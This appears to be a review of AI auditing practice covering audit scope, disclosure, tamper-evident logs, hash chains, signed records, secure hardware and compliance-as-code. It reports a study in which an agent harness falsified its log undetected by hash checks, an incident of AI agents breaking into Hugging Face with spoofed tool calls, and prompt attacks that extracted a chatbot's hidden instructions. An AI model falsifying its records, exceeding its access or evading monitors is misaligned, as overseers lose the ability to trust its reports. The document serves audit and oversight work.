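These counts come from the paper's text, and its table gives slightly higher counts for every stage except the last. Neither set adds up to 390, perhaps because some tools serve more than one purpose.

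The tools are concentrated in the middle stages of an audit. Auditors have many tools for measuring a model's fairness once they know which model to examine, but few for finding harmful models or getting them fixed. Tools for standards are the largest category, but only 8% of them include code or data, which limits their practical use. The practitioners often built their own tools or adapted existing ones, and some complained of a gap between legal staff and engineers.

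Some of these shortages matter less inside a company. An internal auditor can send her report to the board without special software, and she doesn't need a web scraper to get her employer's data. But she needs as much help as an outsider in discovering harms, because most of the people who suffer them don't work for the company.

### Who chooses what to audit

SMACTR leaves a company free to audit only its safest systems. A milder version of this problem can easily arise without any bad intent, as it did at AstraZeneca. The auditors had no list of projects and the business units knew their own, so the units being audited helped select the sample.

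Mökander and Floridi reasonably argue for limiting the scope of audits, because auditing every statistical routine would duplicate existing checks and excessive red tape could delay medicines that save lives. This justifies examining low-risk systems lightly, but it doesn't justify letting a project's owners decide whether anyone examines it. A company could fix much of this problem by having someone outside the business units keep an inventory of its AI systems and letting the auditor select some of them at random.

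The inventory would have to include purchased systems. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to existing procurement checks and applying the same requirements to purchased systems and those built in-house. Otherwise, a company might avoid the requirements by outsourcing its most sensitive projects.

### Who gets to read the findings

The published account of AstraZeneca's audit describes the process in detail but doesn't give the auditors' verdict on any individual AI system. The public knows this much only because the company let two academics observe the audit. capAI's protocol is confidential by design, and its public scorecard is optional.

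The case for confidentiality is that people speak more frankly when their words will not appear in the press. *capAI* presents its layers of disclosure as a way to give companies a trusted setting in which to learn from their mistakes. That seems right for interview notes and early drafts, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding a finding from people who could be hurt by not knowing it. A hospital with many Paget's patients, for example, would certainly want to know about the fracture detector.

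The medical audit handles disclosure better. Liu and colleagues want developers and users to share the summary report, and to tell clinicians about findings that affect patient care. They also want auditors to report errors to regulators even if someone caught them in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguard. A company outside medicine could adopt a similar rule and publish its main findings without releasing every document behind them.

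### Whether an auditor can stop a launch

SMACTR leaves the launch decision to the company's leaders, and using a different procedure does not by itself solve this problem. *capAI* concedes that power imbalances may prevent anyone from correcting the flaws an audit reveals.

Hospitals sometimes use a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance that everyone involved agrees on in advance. If a system falls below it, the hospital withdraws the system immediately. The auditor then only has to show that performance is below the minimum, which is easier than persuading a manager to abandon a product just before launch.

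A hard stop works only if somebody can measure performance while the system is in use. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals often don't routinely record the correct answer for each case, so they may have to rely on complaints and reports of harm. The choice of measure matters too. A hard stop at an overall error rate of 5% would not have stopped the fracture detector, even though it failed half the patients with abnormal bones. The company would need separate limits for the groups most at risk, so it would need some idea beforehand of who they are.

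Leaders could still raise a limit when a system is about to cross it, but an advance commitment would at least leave a record of the change. The auditor's chances of resisting the change also depend on whom she reports to.

### The people on the receiving end

Raji and colleagues wanted members of marginalised groups on the ethics review board, but later procedures do little to involve the people a system affects. All four of capAI's respondents work for the company. For the medical audit, Liu and colleagues suggest involving developers, users (mainly clinicians) and domain experts. AstraZeneca consulted employees, academics, industry experts and other "stakeholders" about its principles, but Mökander and Floridi do not say whether these other stakeholders included patients.

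This criticism has good support. The practitioners in Ojewale and colleagues' study largely agreed that they needed to hear from affected people to discover harms they would not think of themselves. Only six of the 184 tools for standards helped affected people take part in setting the standards.

Outsiders can contribute to an audit even if, as companies may object, they lack the technical knowledge to judge a model. A customer can tell the auditor that a smile detector misses her smile, and the auditor can then work out why. Twitter went further when it used a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to have the public examine its image-cropping algorithm. Companies can also object that inviting a few outsiders to a meeting may be only for show. Some of the practitioners shared this worry, which they called "participation washing", and wanted participants to be paid fairly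 and to have a say in development as well as in the audit.

### Ritual and audit washing

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals of verification, which comfort people without giving them much information about the work being audited. AstraZeneca's audit is open to this objection because the auditors examined the company's procedures without testing what its AI systems did. One employee preparing for it reminded colleagues that the audit was not the reason for the work.

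Mökander and Floridi defend process audits because such audits require less access to confidential data and can improve systems that the company has not built yet. The auditors asked open-ended questions rather than working through a yes-or-no checklist, and the most productive moments came when they and the company's experts argued about how to measure fairness. The audit therefore seems to have been more than a ritual. But Mökander and Floridi accept that an audit without technical tests cannot verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time.

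The audit of the fracture detector is the best counterexample to the criticism that auditing is a ritual, because it produced an unwelcome number that nobody had before. Adding tests would therefore answer much of that criticism. Someone should also record whether the findings changed any decision, because a company can run excellent tests and ignore the results.

A more serious accusation is audit washing, the term Ojewale and colleagues use for audits that give false assurance. They also warn that internal audits may exclude remedies such as abolishing a system. An audit that ends in a list of improvements can make it seem settled that the product should exist. Outsiders can also give false assurance when a company controls their access. One auditor complained that companies tend to let in people who are "willing to say nice things", and a journalist told the researchers that "inside access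 can actually be a trap" because it shows so little of the whole.

None of the cases here documents a company using an audit to hide a problem it knew about, though such a company would be unlikely to invite researchers to watch. Companies do have the opportunity. *capAI* requires a company to complete the confidential review before it assembles the public scorecard. Van Schaik dropped this requirement from his software to make it more convenient, reasoning that companies would want to adapt their tone to the audience. A company could therefore use the software to publish a scorecard for a system it had never reviewed.

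## Keeping records that an auditor can trust

A company can publish a scorecard without reviewing the system, but it would struggle to produce records of a review. Some development records are created automatically. Version-control software keeps each change to the code with its author and date, and a training script usually saves its settings and scores. People have to write the rest, such as model cards and approvals, and they put it off when they are busy.

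### What each record can prove

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. Investigators would need to know which version of the model answered, which instructions and settings it ran with, and who had approved it. In many companies, those facts are scattered across unconnected experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

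| Record | What it holds | What it can help to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Intended uses, test results for different groups | What the company told users at release | Whether the results are right, and what has changed since |
| Datasheet | A dataset's origin, contents and gaps | What the team knew about the data | Whether the team trained on this dataset |
| Experiment log | Code version, data version, settings and scores for each training run | Which run produced the model, and what else the team tried | Why the team chose that run |
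| Operating log | Time, model version, settings, inputs and outputs | What the system did in a particular case | Whether anyone relied on the output |
| Approval | Who allowed which version, for what use and why | Who is responsible | Whether that person read the test results |
| Bill of materials | The software, data and models in the system | Whether the system contains a part that later proves faulty | Whether the parts suit the purpose |

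Model cards and datasheets are snapshots compiled by hand. Experiment logs are continuous, but engineers keep them for their own use and often leave out who approved a change. Ojewale and colleagues want both kinds of information in one chronological log, with a shared identifier that links each decision to a model version. A waiver, which is permission to depart from a standard control for a limited time or purpose, gets its own type of entry. An auditor can filter for these entries to list the times the company knowingly set aside its own rules.

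Software can produce some of this evidence during training. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues built a toolkit that records the software versions, the type of graphics chip, and digital fingerprints of the data and the finished weights. Engineers can use it without changing their training code.

The usefulness of a bill of materials depends on how specific its entries are. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a sample for a model that predicts cancer risk. The sample contains a fingerprint of the model file, which an auditor can check against the file in use. For the training data, it lists the name, version and ID number of a cancer registry dataset. An auditor can use these details to request the dataset, but not to confirm that the data she receives is the data used in training.

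### How complete the documents are

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of the models there had a model card. The median card was 238 words and the shortest was 11 characters. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined which topics 100 cards covered. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 60% covered uses to avoid, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can explain the model's outputs.

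Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. About 73% of the bills listed a licence and 39% listed a dataset. All of them had a model description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

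Even 54 is slightly inflated, because 20 of the 100 points are for fields that the tool can fill in by itself, such as a serial number. But the tool may also overlook information that a publisher did provide. Almost every model scored exactly 40% on one category, which seems to result from how the tool works rather than from what thousands of separate publishers did.

These studies cover public models, many of them from hobbyists, and an internal auditor may find fuller files at her own company. But full files can still be wrong, as with the datasheet that had the skin-tone figures for the photo booth filled in but swapped. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 model cards and found only a weak link between how much they documented and how well the models performed.

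### Hashes and hash chains

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has changed a record since it was written. She can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the bank gives its auditor the hash of its test data in March, she can hash the file again in October and compare the two to see whether it is still the same file.

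A hash chain applies this to a log. The program calculates each new hash from the latest entry and the previous hash:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>i</sub>)

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the i-th log entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose the bank's log has three entries. Real hashes are much longer than these invented ones.

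| i | Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Team trains version 7 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Gap between neighbourhoods is 2.6 points (edited to 1.6) | 7be0 | c83d |
| 3 | Manager approves version 7 | 19f5 | 5062 |

The bank's limit is two points, so the manager should not have approved version 7. Somebody changes the 2.6 in entry 2 to 1.6 to hide this. The second hash changes because its input includes entry 2. The third hash also changes, although nobody touched entry 3, because its input includes the second hash. In a log with a million entries, every hash from the second onwards would change.

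If a forger edits entry 2 but leaves the old hashes in place, a program that recalculates the chain will find a mismatch at that entry. The forger can avoid this by also recalculating and saving the second and third hashes, which takes a fraction of a second and leaves the file internally consistent.

The auditor can catch the careful forger only if someone whose records the forger can't change received a hash after the first one before the edit. If she has 19f5 in her own files, she will notice that the chain now ends in 5062. A copy of the first hash, a41c, would not help because it is the same in both versions. A copy of 7be0 would expose the edit but not the deletion of entry 3.

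The open-source library by Ojewale and colleagues checks a log by recalculating its chain, so on its own it would catch only a forger who didn't recalculate the chain after changing the log. They suggest outside timestamps as a stronger option, and an auditor should probably treat these as essential. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that the auditor still has to trust an operator who runs both the system and its log.

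A company can easily give hashes to an outsider without showing anyone the log. A timestamping service can hold the latest hash, or the company can post it to a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite, like the ones that record website security certificates. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier research on a related structure in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was only three kilobytes.

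### Events that nobody logged

A chain protects only the records entered in it. If the bank's team ran the fairness test on a Friday, disliked the result and never logged it, the chain would have no gap. The chain would also preserve 1.6 if somebody had typed that figure in the first place. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

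*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a coding agent's log can be false and still pass a hash-chain check. The agent runs inside a harness, software that calls tools for the model and also writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its log while it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed its check in all 28.

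Reading the logs carefully did not help much in detecting alterations. The researchers made one change to a copy of each of 115 logs and asked three AI models to spot the altered copies. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the untouched logs. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the untouched logs. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the untouched logs.

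The successful method compared the first log with a second one that the harness could not write to. The second log recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that the agent started and the files that it changed. Anything missing from the first log was an omission, and anything that appeared only there was an invention or an alteration. This comparison detected all 28 falsified runs. In a stricter test on 84 new runs, with rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented text raised no false alarms on the untouched logs.

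The second log also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used harness SWE-agent rejected a reply from the model, for example because it contained several tool calls at once, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Their test runs lasted seven minutes at most, so it is still unclear how well the method works for agents that run for days.

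*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) considers a firm that states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The agent logs its actions, an authorisation server logs the permissions that people grant, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. If the permission log is complete, one delivered email from the agent with no matching permission disproves the claim. If the firm has lost the permission log for that hour, the auditor should report that she can't decide and name the missing record.

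Proving that the firm kept its promise is harder. Suppose a person approved every email in March. Now suppose instead that the agent also sent one unapproved email and left it out of its log. If the agent and the team that runs it wrote all the records, the records are identical in both cases, so an auditor can't reliably conclude from them that the firm kept its promise. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because both sets of records would pass those checks. Zhao and colleagues prove this result under stated assumptions, including that the independent record-keepers are accurate, but did not test the method on a real company.

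The bank can already check part of its scoring log against its payment system. If the payment system shows 412 new loans in a month and the scoring log shows scores for only 397 of them, the auditor can ask about the other 15. Refused applicants never reach the payment system, so she would need another record for them, perhaps from the system that sends the letters. *HANSARD* (2026) suggests that independent observers number every message on the channels they watch, so that a gap in the numbers shows that a message is missing. They would still miss any message sent through another channel.

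### Signed build records

A digital signature shows who vouched for a record. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that the record has not changed since it was signed. Software companies already sign statements about how they built a program and what parts they used, in formats such as SLSA and in-toto. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) calls these statements strong evidence of what a file is and how it was made, but warns against treating them as proof that the file meets a requirement, that a person had the authority to approve it, or that the system is safe.

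*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to training. Engineers give their data, starting model and settings to a platform, which trains the model, hashes everything and signs a bill of materials. The record-keeping took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

The auditor no longer has to trust the engineers' account, but she has to trust the platform and whoever guards its signing key. The engineers also lose a good deal of freedom, because the prototype runs only a few approved types of training and no custom scripts. A frontier AI developer would find that very hard to accept. The prototype also can't detect poisoned data in a valid format, so it would hash the data, train on them and sign the result.

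*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record that links each code change made by AI agents to the agent sessions behind it. The usual history of a codebase shows what changed, but not which model and tools an agent used. A company would block any change without a valid record. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, do not report putting the system into operation. They acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the record includes every session or that its contents are true.

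### Tests inside secure hardware

An outsider with a signed test result still has to trust that the company ran that test on that model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) removes much of this uncertainty with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter.

The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains a hash of the software it has loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for anyone who receives one. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash must match software the recipient trusts, and the statement must include a fresh random number the recipient supplied, so nobody can reuse an old attestation.

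The auditor agrees on the test with a regulator. The auditor and the developer each check the sealed environment's attestation. The auditor then sends it the test and the developer sends it the model, both encrypted so that neither party can see what the other sent. The environment runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. Users can later confirm that the model answering them is the one that got the score.

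The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in the sealed environment cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes), compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the sealed environment and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The sealed processor therefore cost about 48 times as much to use as the graphics chip, and it was about 110 times slower. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost overhead of 21.7 times, but by their own table that figure is for the unsealed processor.

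They also had to compress the model to fit it in. The compressed model answered 51% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 59% for the uncompressed model on the graphics chip. An attestation can show that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, so an audit of the compressed model does not fully cover a developer who releases the full one.

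Newer hardware removes most of this overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the secure mode on Nvidia's graphics chips adds under 7% overhead for a small Llama model and close to zero for a larger one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version of this mode that protects several chips working together, which large models need. Producing and checking the attestation took about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026).

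The remaining obstacle is that companies don't offer it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any such protection for their models, and none of the four vendors it examined offers Nvidia's secure mode through the interface customers use.

The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that makers of the faster systems have given up some resistance to physical attack, which matters if the company under audit owns the building that houses the machine. The hardware does not guarantee the quality of the test either, so a developer could run a weak test on a dangerous model and receive a genuine attestation of a reassuring score.

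### Privacy, volume and suppliers

A log detailed enough to show why the bank refused a loan contains the applicant's income and debts. It also records what the loan officers do. Recording how long officers kept each file open would help show whether they actually reviewed it, but a manager could use the same figures to rank staff by speed. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal details out of the main log where possible, restricting who can read it, and logging each time someone does.

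The bank can put only a hash of the application in the chain and store the text elsewhere, so that it can delete the text when the law requires it without breaking the chain. The auditor can't recover a deleted application from its hash, so if the applicant later complains, the auditor can read the application only if the applicant kept a copy. The auditor can use the hash to confirm that the copy is genuine. Hashes also don't reliably hide short facts such as income, since anyone can hash every plausible income and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, as long as the bank keeps the number secret.

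Agents produce far more text than a loan model. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, the second log took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, though they calculate 1.08 would have been enough. Storage is cheap, so finding people to read all the text is the harder problem. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they were not supposed to share, and spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

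Random sampling would probably have found the spoofed calls, but it is a poor way to find rare events. An auditor who reads 200 of 10,000 sessions has a 2% chance of seeing the one in which an agent emailed a customer file to a stranger. It makes more sense to keep a complete, independent record of the few kinds of action that can do serious harm, such as payments, deletions and emails to outsiders, and to have software test the rest against written rules.

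Suppliers hold part of the evidence too. If the bank builds its chatbot on another company's model, that company has the training records and may not want to share them, as AstraZeneca's auditors found when they asked about a partner's data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the supplier publish a signed reference to the relevant log entry, with a few harmless details such as the model's version and hash. The bank's auditor could then confirm that the entry exists and matches the model in use, but she would still have to trust the supplier about what the entry contains.

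A supplier's records can also protect against a bank rewriting its own logs, because the bank cannot rewrite the supplier's copies. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 new runs, and every copy matched their second log exactly. An auditor can use these copies only if the provider still has them and will hand them over, so the bank needs to get both commitments in the contract before anything goes wrong.

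## Writing compliance rules as code

The imaginary bank's nightly script for unreviewed refusals is a small example of compliance-as-code, in which someone turns a written rule into a test that software can run and report on. If other teams at the bank write scripts in their own formats, the auditor has to learn each format before she can compare the results. Many teams write no such tests. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that most teams keep compliance in risk registers and slide decks, apart from the code that trains the model, so the evidence is six months old by the time an auditor asks for it.

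One proposal is to write compliance rules for AI in a format already used in computer security, and to have the training software produce evidence of compliance as it runs.

### A common format for rules and results

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a format from the US standards institute NIST, represents controls and assessment results as structured text files that programs can read and engineers can store next to their code. According to Cilla Ugarte and colleagues, FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires OSCAL for every approval. *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025) lists healthcare, finance, privacy and workplace safety as other fields the format suits.

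An OSCAL catalog is a library of controls, and a profile selects the ones that apply in a particular setting, such as credit scoring under the AI Act. A component definition describes how a tool implements those controls. The assessment plan sets out what to test and against which criteria, the assessment results record the outcome, and a plan of action and milestones tracks fixes for whatever failed.

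NIST's *Assessment Plan Model v1.2.1 XML Format Index* describes an assessment plan as holding information that an assessor typically provides while preparing an assessment. In the AI version, the company's own compliance officer writes the plan. An auditor who receives one should remember that the company chose the tests.

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties that a control can have. Four define the test: the measure, the comparison (such as "greater than"), the threshold and the severity of a failure. Five specify when and how to run the test, and on what. Another four link the control to the risk it addresses, the planned treatment of that risk, and the company's objective and policy. The last three record why the threshold is defensible, what remaining risk the company accepts, and whom it consulted.

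Those last three give an auditor the reasons for a threshold, though the reasons may not be good. For example, the sample policy for a credit model under EU law justifies its limit by citing "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)", which comes from the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

### One control, from policy file to repair item

The system has three layers, for policy, evidence and enforcement. An age-discrimination control from the credit-scoring example passes through all three.

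In the policy layer, the compliance officer writes that the disparate impact ratio for age must be above 0.50. Disparate impact compares how often two groups get the favourable outcome:

Disparate impact = favourable rate in the disadvantaged group ÷ favourable rate in the advantaged group

If a bank approves 60% of younger applicants and 80% of older ones, the ratio is 0.75. The bank would fail the four-fifths rule of thumb, which came up in New York's hiring audits, because its ratio is below 0.80. *Group Fairness Metrics* explains that for more than two groups, analysts can divide the lowest rate by the highest. The limit of 0.50 for age is much looser than four-fifths, and the published policy gives no reason for it.

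An engineer then tells the software which column of the data contains age. Venturalitica's *Level 1*, a tutorial for the toolkit, calls this division of labour a "handshake" in which the officer sets the requirement, the engineer maps it to the data, and neither can act alone.

For the evidence layer, the engineer wraps the training script in a command that starts seven probes. Three produce the hashes, the bill of materials and the description of the computing environment. The other four trace which library functions the script calls, record hardware use, estimate carbon emissions and verify enforcement.

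The enforcement layer looks up the measure in a library of functions, calculates it and compares it with the threshold. In the example, the age ratio was 0.286. The software records this as an observation and adds a finding that the control is "not-satisfied". It then creates a risk entry listing the measure, value, threshold and affected groups, and opens a repair item in the plan of action. If the officer filled in the links, an auditor can trace the failure from the repair item back to the company policy behind the control.

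The control's mode determines what happens after a failure. In monitor mode the software only logs the failure, in warn mode it also alerts the team, and in block mode it stops the run. Block mode is similar to a hospital's hard stop because the company decides the consequence before it knows the result.

A control can also be missing from the results. According to Venturalitica's *Policy Authoring Guide*, a control is "silently skipped" if the engineer doesn't supply the data it needs. A team that forgets to supply the model's predictions could therefore get a report with no failures in the model's behaviour, because nothing tested it. An auditor should check that the results contain as many findings as the policy has controls.

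### The credit-scoring run

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 German loan records, a public dataset that researchers have used for decades. They checked three controls on the data before training and two on the finished model.

| When | Control | Required | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class imbalance | Above 0.20 | 0.429 | Pass |
| Before training | Disparate impact, gender | Above 0.80 | 0.818 | Pass |
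| Before training | Disparate impact, age | Above 0.50 | 0.286 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | At least 0.70 | 0.795 | Pass |
| After training | Gap between genders in positive predictions | Below 0.10 | 0.012 | Pass |

In block mode, the age result would have halted training. The demonstration carried on, with a correction for gender that gives each record a weight:

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) ÷ P(g, y)

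Here g is the person's group, y is the loan outcome, and P is a share of all the records. In the paper's count, women with good loans make up 20.1% of the records. If gender and repayment were unrelated, the figure would be 31% × 70%, or 21.7%, so each of these records gets a weight of 21.7 ÷ 20.1, about 1.08. Records of women with bad loans get about 0.85. Men's records get about 0.97 for good loans and 1.08 for bad ones. In the weighted data, 70% of each group has a good loan, so the model learns less of the difference in repayment between the groups.

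The two results after training come from the reweighted model. The paper doesn't give the same figures for an unweighted model, so readers can't tell how much the correction helped or how much it reduced accuracy. The correction also addressed gender, which had passed, rather than age, which had failed and was left for a later cycle.

A smaller problem is that the class imbalance control doesn't calculate what the policy describes. The policy says the smaller class must be at least 20% of the dataset, but the control divides the smaller class by the larger one. Bad loans are 30% of this dataset, but the result is 0.429, because 300 bad loans are divided by 700 good ones. A dataset with only 18% bad loans would score 0.22 and pass, although it would break the rule as written.

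### Checking the gender result by hand

In the table, gender passes with a ratio of 0.818. The paper's discussion of the same run gives "positive rates" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The paper does not explain why the two ratios differ or what "positive" means.

The dataset's documentation helps with both questions. Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data* breaks down the good and bad loans by personal status, but swaps the two column headings. *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the dataset's page in a repository at the University of California, Irvine, gives the labels for the groups.

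| Group, as originally labelled | Good loans | Bad loans | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorced or separated men | 30 | 20 | 60.0% |
| Divorced, separated or married women | 201 | 109 | 64.8% |
| Single men | 402 | 146 | 73.4% |
| Married or widowed men | 67 | 25 | 72.8% |

Of the 310 women, 109 had bad loans (35.16%), as did 191 of the 690 men (27.68%). "Positive" therefore means a bad loan in the paper's group rates, and 0.787 is the men's rate of bad loans divided by the women's. Disparate impact is supposed to compare favourable outcomes, which here are good loans. The rates of good loans are 64.84% for women and 72.32% for men, which by our calculation gives a ratio of 0.897, and that passes.

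The 0.818 seems to come instead from comparing divorced men with single men. In Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle*, a walkthrough of the same example, the engineer maps "gender" to the column that combines sex with marital status. Dividing the lowest share of good loans in the table (divorced men) by the highest (single men) gives 0.600 ÷ 0.734 = 0.818, again by our calculation. If the software did this, the women's rate could have been anything between 60% and 73.4% without changing the result of the gender test.

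Even 0.897 is not a reliable figure for women. UCI's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, reports severe coding errors in the original and says that sex "cannot be recovered" from this column, because single men share a code with women who are not single. The data also cover only loans that a bank granted between 1973 and 1975, so the test before training compares repayment rates and does not measure refusals.

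The right finding would be that these records can't show how the lender treated women. The software can't report this, because it marks every control as either satisfied or not satisfied.

The age failure looks doubtful too. Penn State gives counts for five age bands, and the share of good loans runs from 57.9% among people aged 25 or under to 75.0% among those aged 60 to 64. By our calculation, the ratio of the lowest share to the highest is 0.772, well above the minimum of 0.50. To get 0.286, the software must have used different groups, probably much narrower ones. Venturalitica calls it a control for "raw age", which suggests a separate group for each year. Some of those groups would be tiny, and if two of seven people of one age repaid and everybody of another age did, the ratio would be 0.286.

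The policy file could prevent much of this by stating which outcome is favourable and which groups to compare, but none of the 16 added properties does so. The equivalent function in AIF360, an open-source fairness library, has a setting for each, although a hurried engineer could leave both at their default values.

### Rules for systems with many suppliers

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also ran their toolkit on a medical model that marks 105 structures in body scans. They downloaded the model ready-made, as a hospital might. The run produced 37 rows of results, but the paper doesn't report the scores, so the run shows only that the toolkit works with a very different kind of model. The paper also wrongly places medical devices under Annex III of the AI Act instead of Annex I.

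*Compliance Cards* (2024) proposes standard forms, called cards, to cover what such tests can't show about a supplier's model. The provider collects one card for the whole project and others for each model and dataset in it, from its own staff or outside suppliers. An algorithm then uses all the cards to predict whether the project complies with the AI Act.

Reading the cards together matters because a fault may lie in the combination. Suppose the bank builds a loan adviser on a purchased language model whose card rules out credit decisions. The model's card and the bank's project description are each fine alone, but the project uses the model for a purpose its card excludes. If the supplier later changes the card, the bank can run the analysis again in seconds.

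The cards contain what people entered about a model or dataset, so a supplier's mistake would pass into the prediction. The OSCAL toolkit instead calculates its figures from the data. The two approaches fit together fairly well, since the bank could test what it can inspect and use cards for the rest. An auditor would want to see which parts of the result rest on cards and which on tests.

### Rules for systems that write text

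The credit model has one kind of output, which an auditor can count, but a chatbot may answer the same question in different words every time. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) argues that the AI Act's technical requirements assume predictable systems and leave seven gaps when a company applies them to generative ones. The paper provides 43 pass-or-fail tests to fill those gaps.

| Gap | What the tests look for |
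|---|---|
| The same input can give different outputs | Records of the retrieved text behind each answer |
| Nobody downstream can document the supplier's training data | The supplier's published summary, and full records for data the company added itself |
| Behaviour changes although the model doesn't | A new assessment after changes to prompts or reference documents |
| The system acts faster than people can review | Human approval before irreversible actions, later or sampled review for the rest |
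| There is no fixed set of right answers | Results of simulated attacks against a declared threshold |
| New abilities appear after the first assessment | Monthly checks for them |
| Bias can lie in tone and framing | Eight measurable features of the text |

Paul and Nandy tried the system on an advisory chatbot in which the third gap had caused trouble. The company rebuilt the chatbot's library of reference documents every week without reassessing it. Over three rebuilds, the share of questions on which the chatbot made things up rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model had not changed, so nothing prompted a review. The new test compares a hash of the library with the hash from the last assessment, and it caught the first rebuild.

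For attacks, Paul and Nandy calculate the required pass rate from three declared numbers:

Required rate = the higher of (minimum floor) and (claimed baseline − tolerated decline)

If a company's documentation claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks and the company tolerates a decline of three points, the chatbot must resist at least 92%, or a minimum floor if that is higher. The formula is transparent, but it lets a company lower its threshold by claiming less. If the company claims only 91% and tolerates the same decline, the threshold drops to 88%, or the floor if that is higher. The floor limits how far the threshold can fall, and the company picks it from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard.

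In the trial, 23% of attacks got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice. The paper reports that both results violated the threshold but doesn't state the threshold. This omission is odd because the system relies on declaring such numbers.

The bias test keeps a question the same and changes a detail about the person asking it, such as age, income or nationality. The software then measures eight features of the answers:

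- how positive the advice is
- the balance between words of caution and words of opportunity
- how much the answer hedges
- how many direct instructions it contains
- its reading level
- the number of claims per 100 tokens
- how often it adds disclaimers or refuses
- how often it gives specific figures

Across 500 questions, three of the eight measures differed significantly between groups, most strongly the balance of caution and the strength of the recommendations. These differences are useful to measure because a chatbot that steers poorer customers towards caution could harm them without using offensive language. But the test passes if there is no statistically significant difference, and small samples rarely produce one. A company could improve its chances of passing by asking 50 questions instead of 500, so the policy should fix the number of questions as well as the threshold.

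Human review has a similar ambiguity. The chatbot's team read 50 of its 12,000 answers a day, and the software flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. The paper doesn't define "detect". If it means finding at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, a random sample of 59 is enough, and 50 is close. If it means estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points, the team would need to read about 385.

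### The comparison with a manual audit

Paul and Nandy compared their software with a team of legal and engineering experts who audited the same systems by hand. The software reproduced all eight of the experts' findings on the chatbot, and all four on a second system that writes marketing copy. The chatbot audit took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 reviewing failures the software flagged. The full set of tests before deployment adds about 45 minutes to each release.

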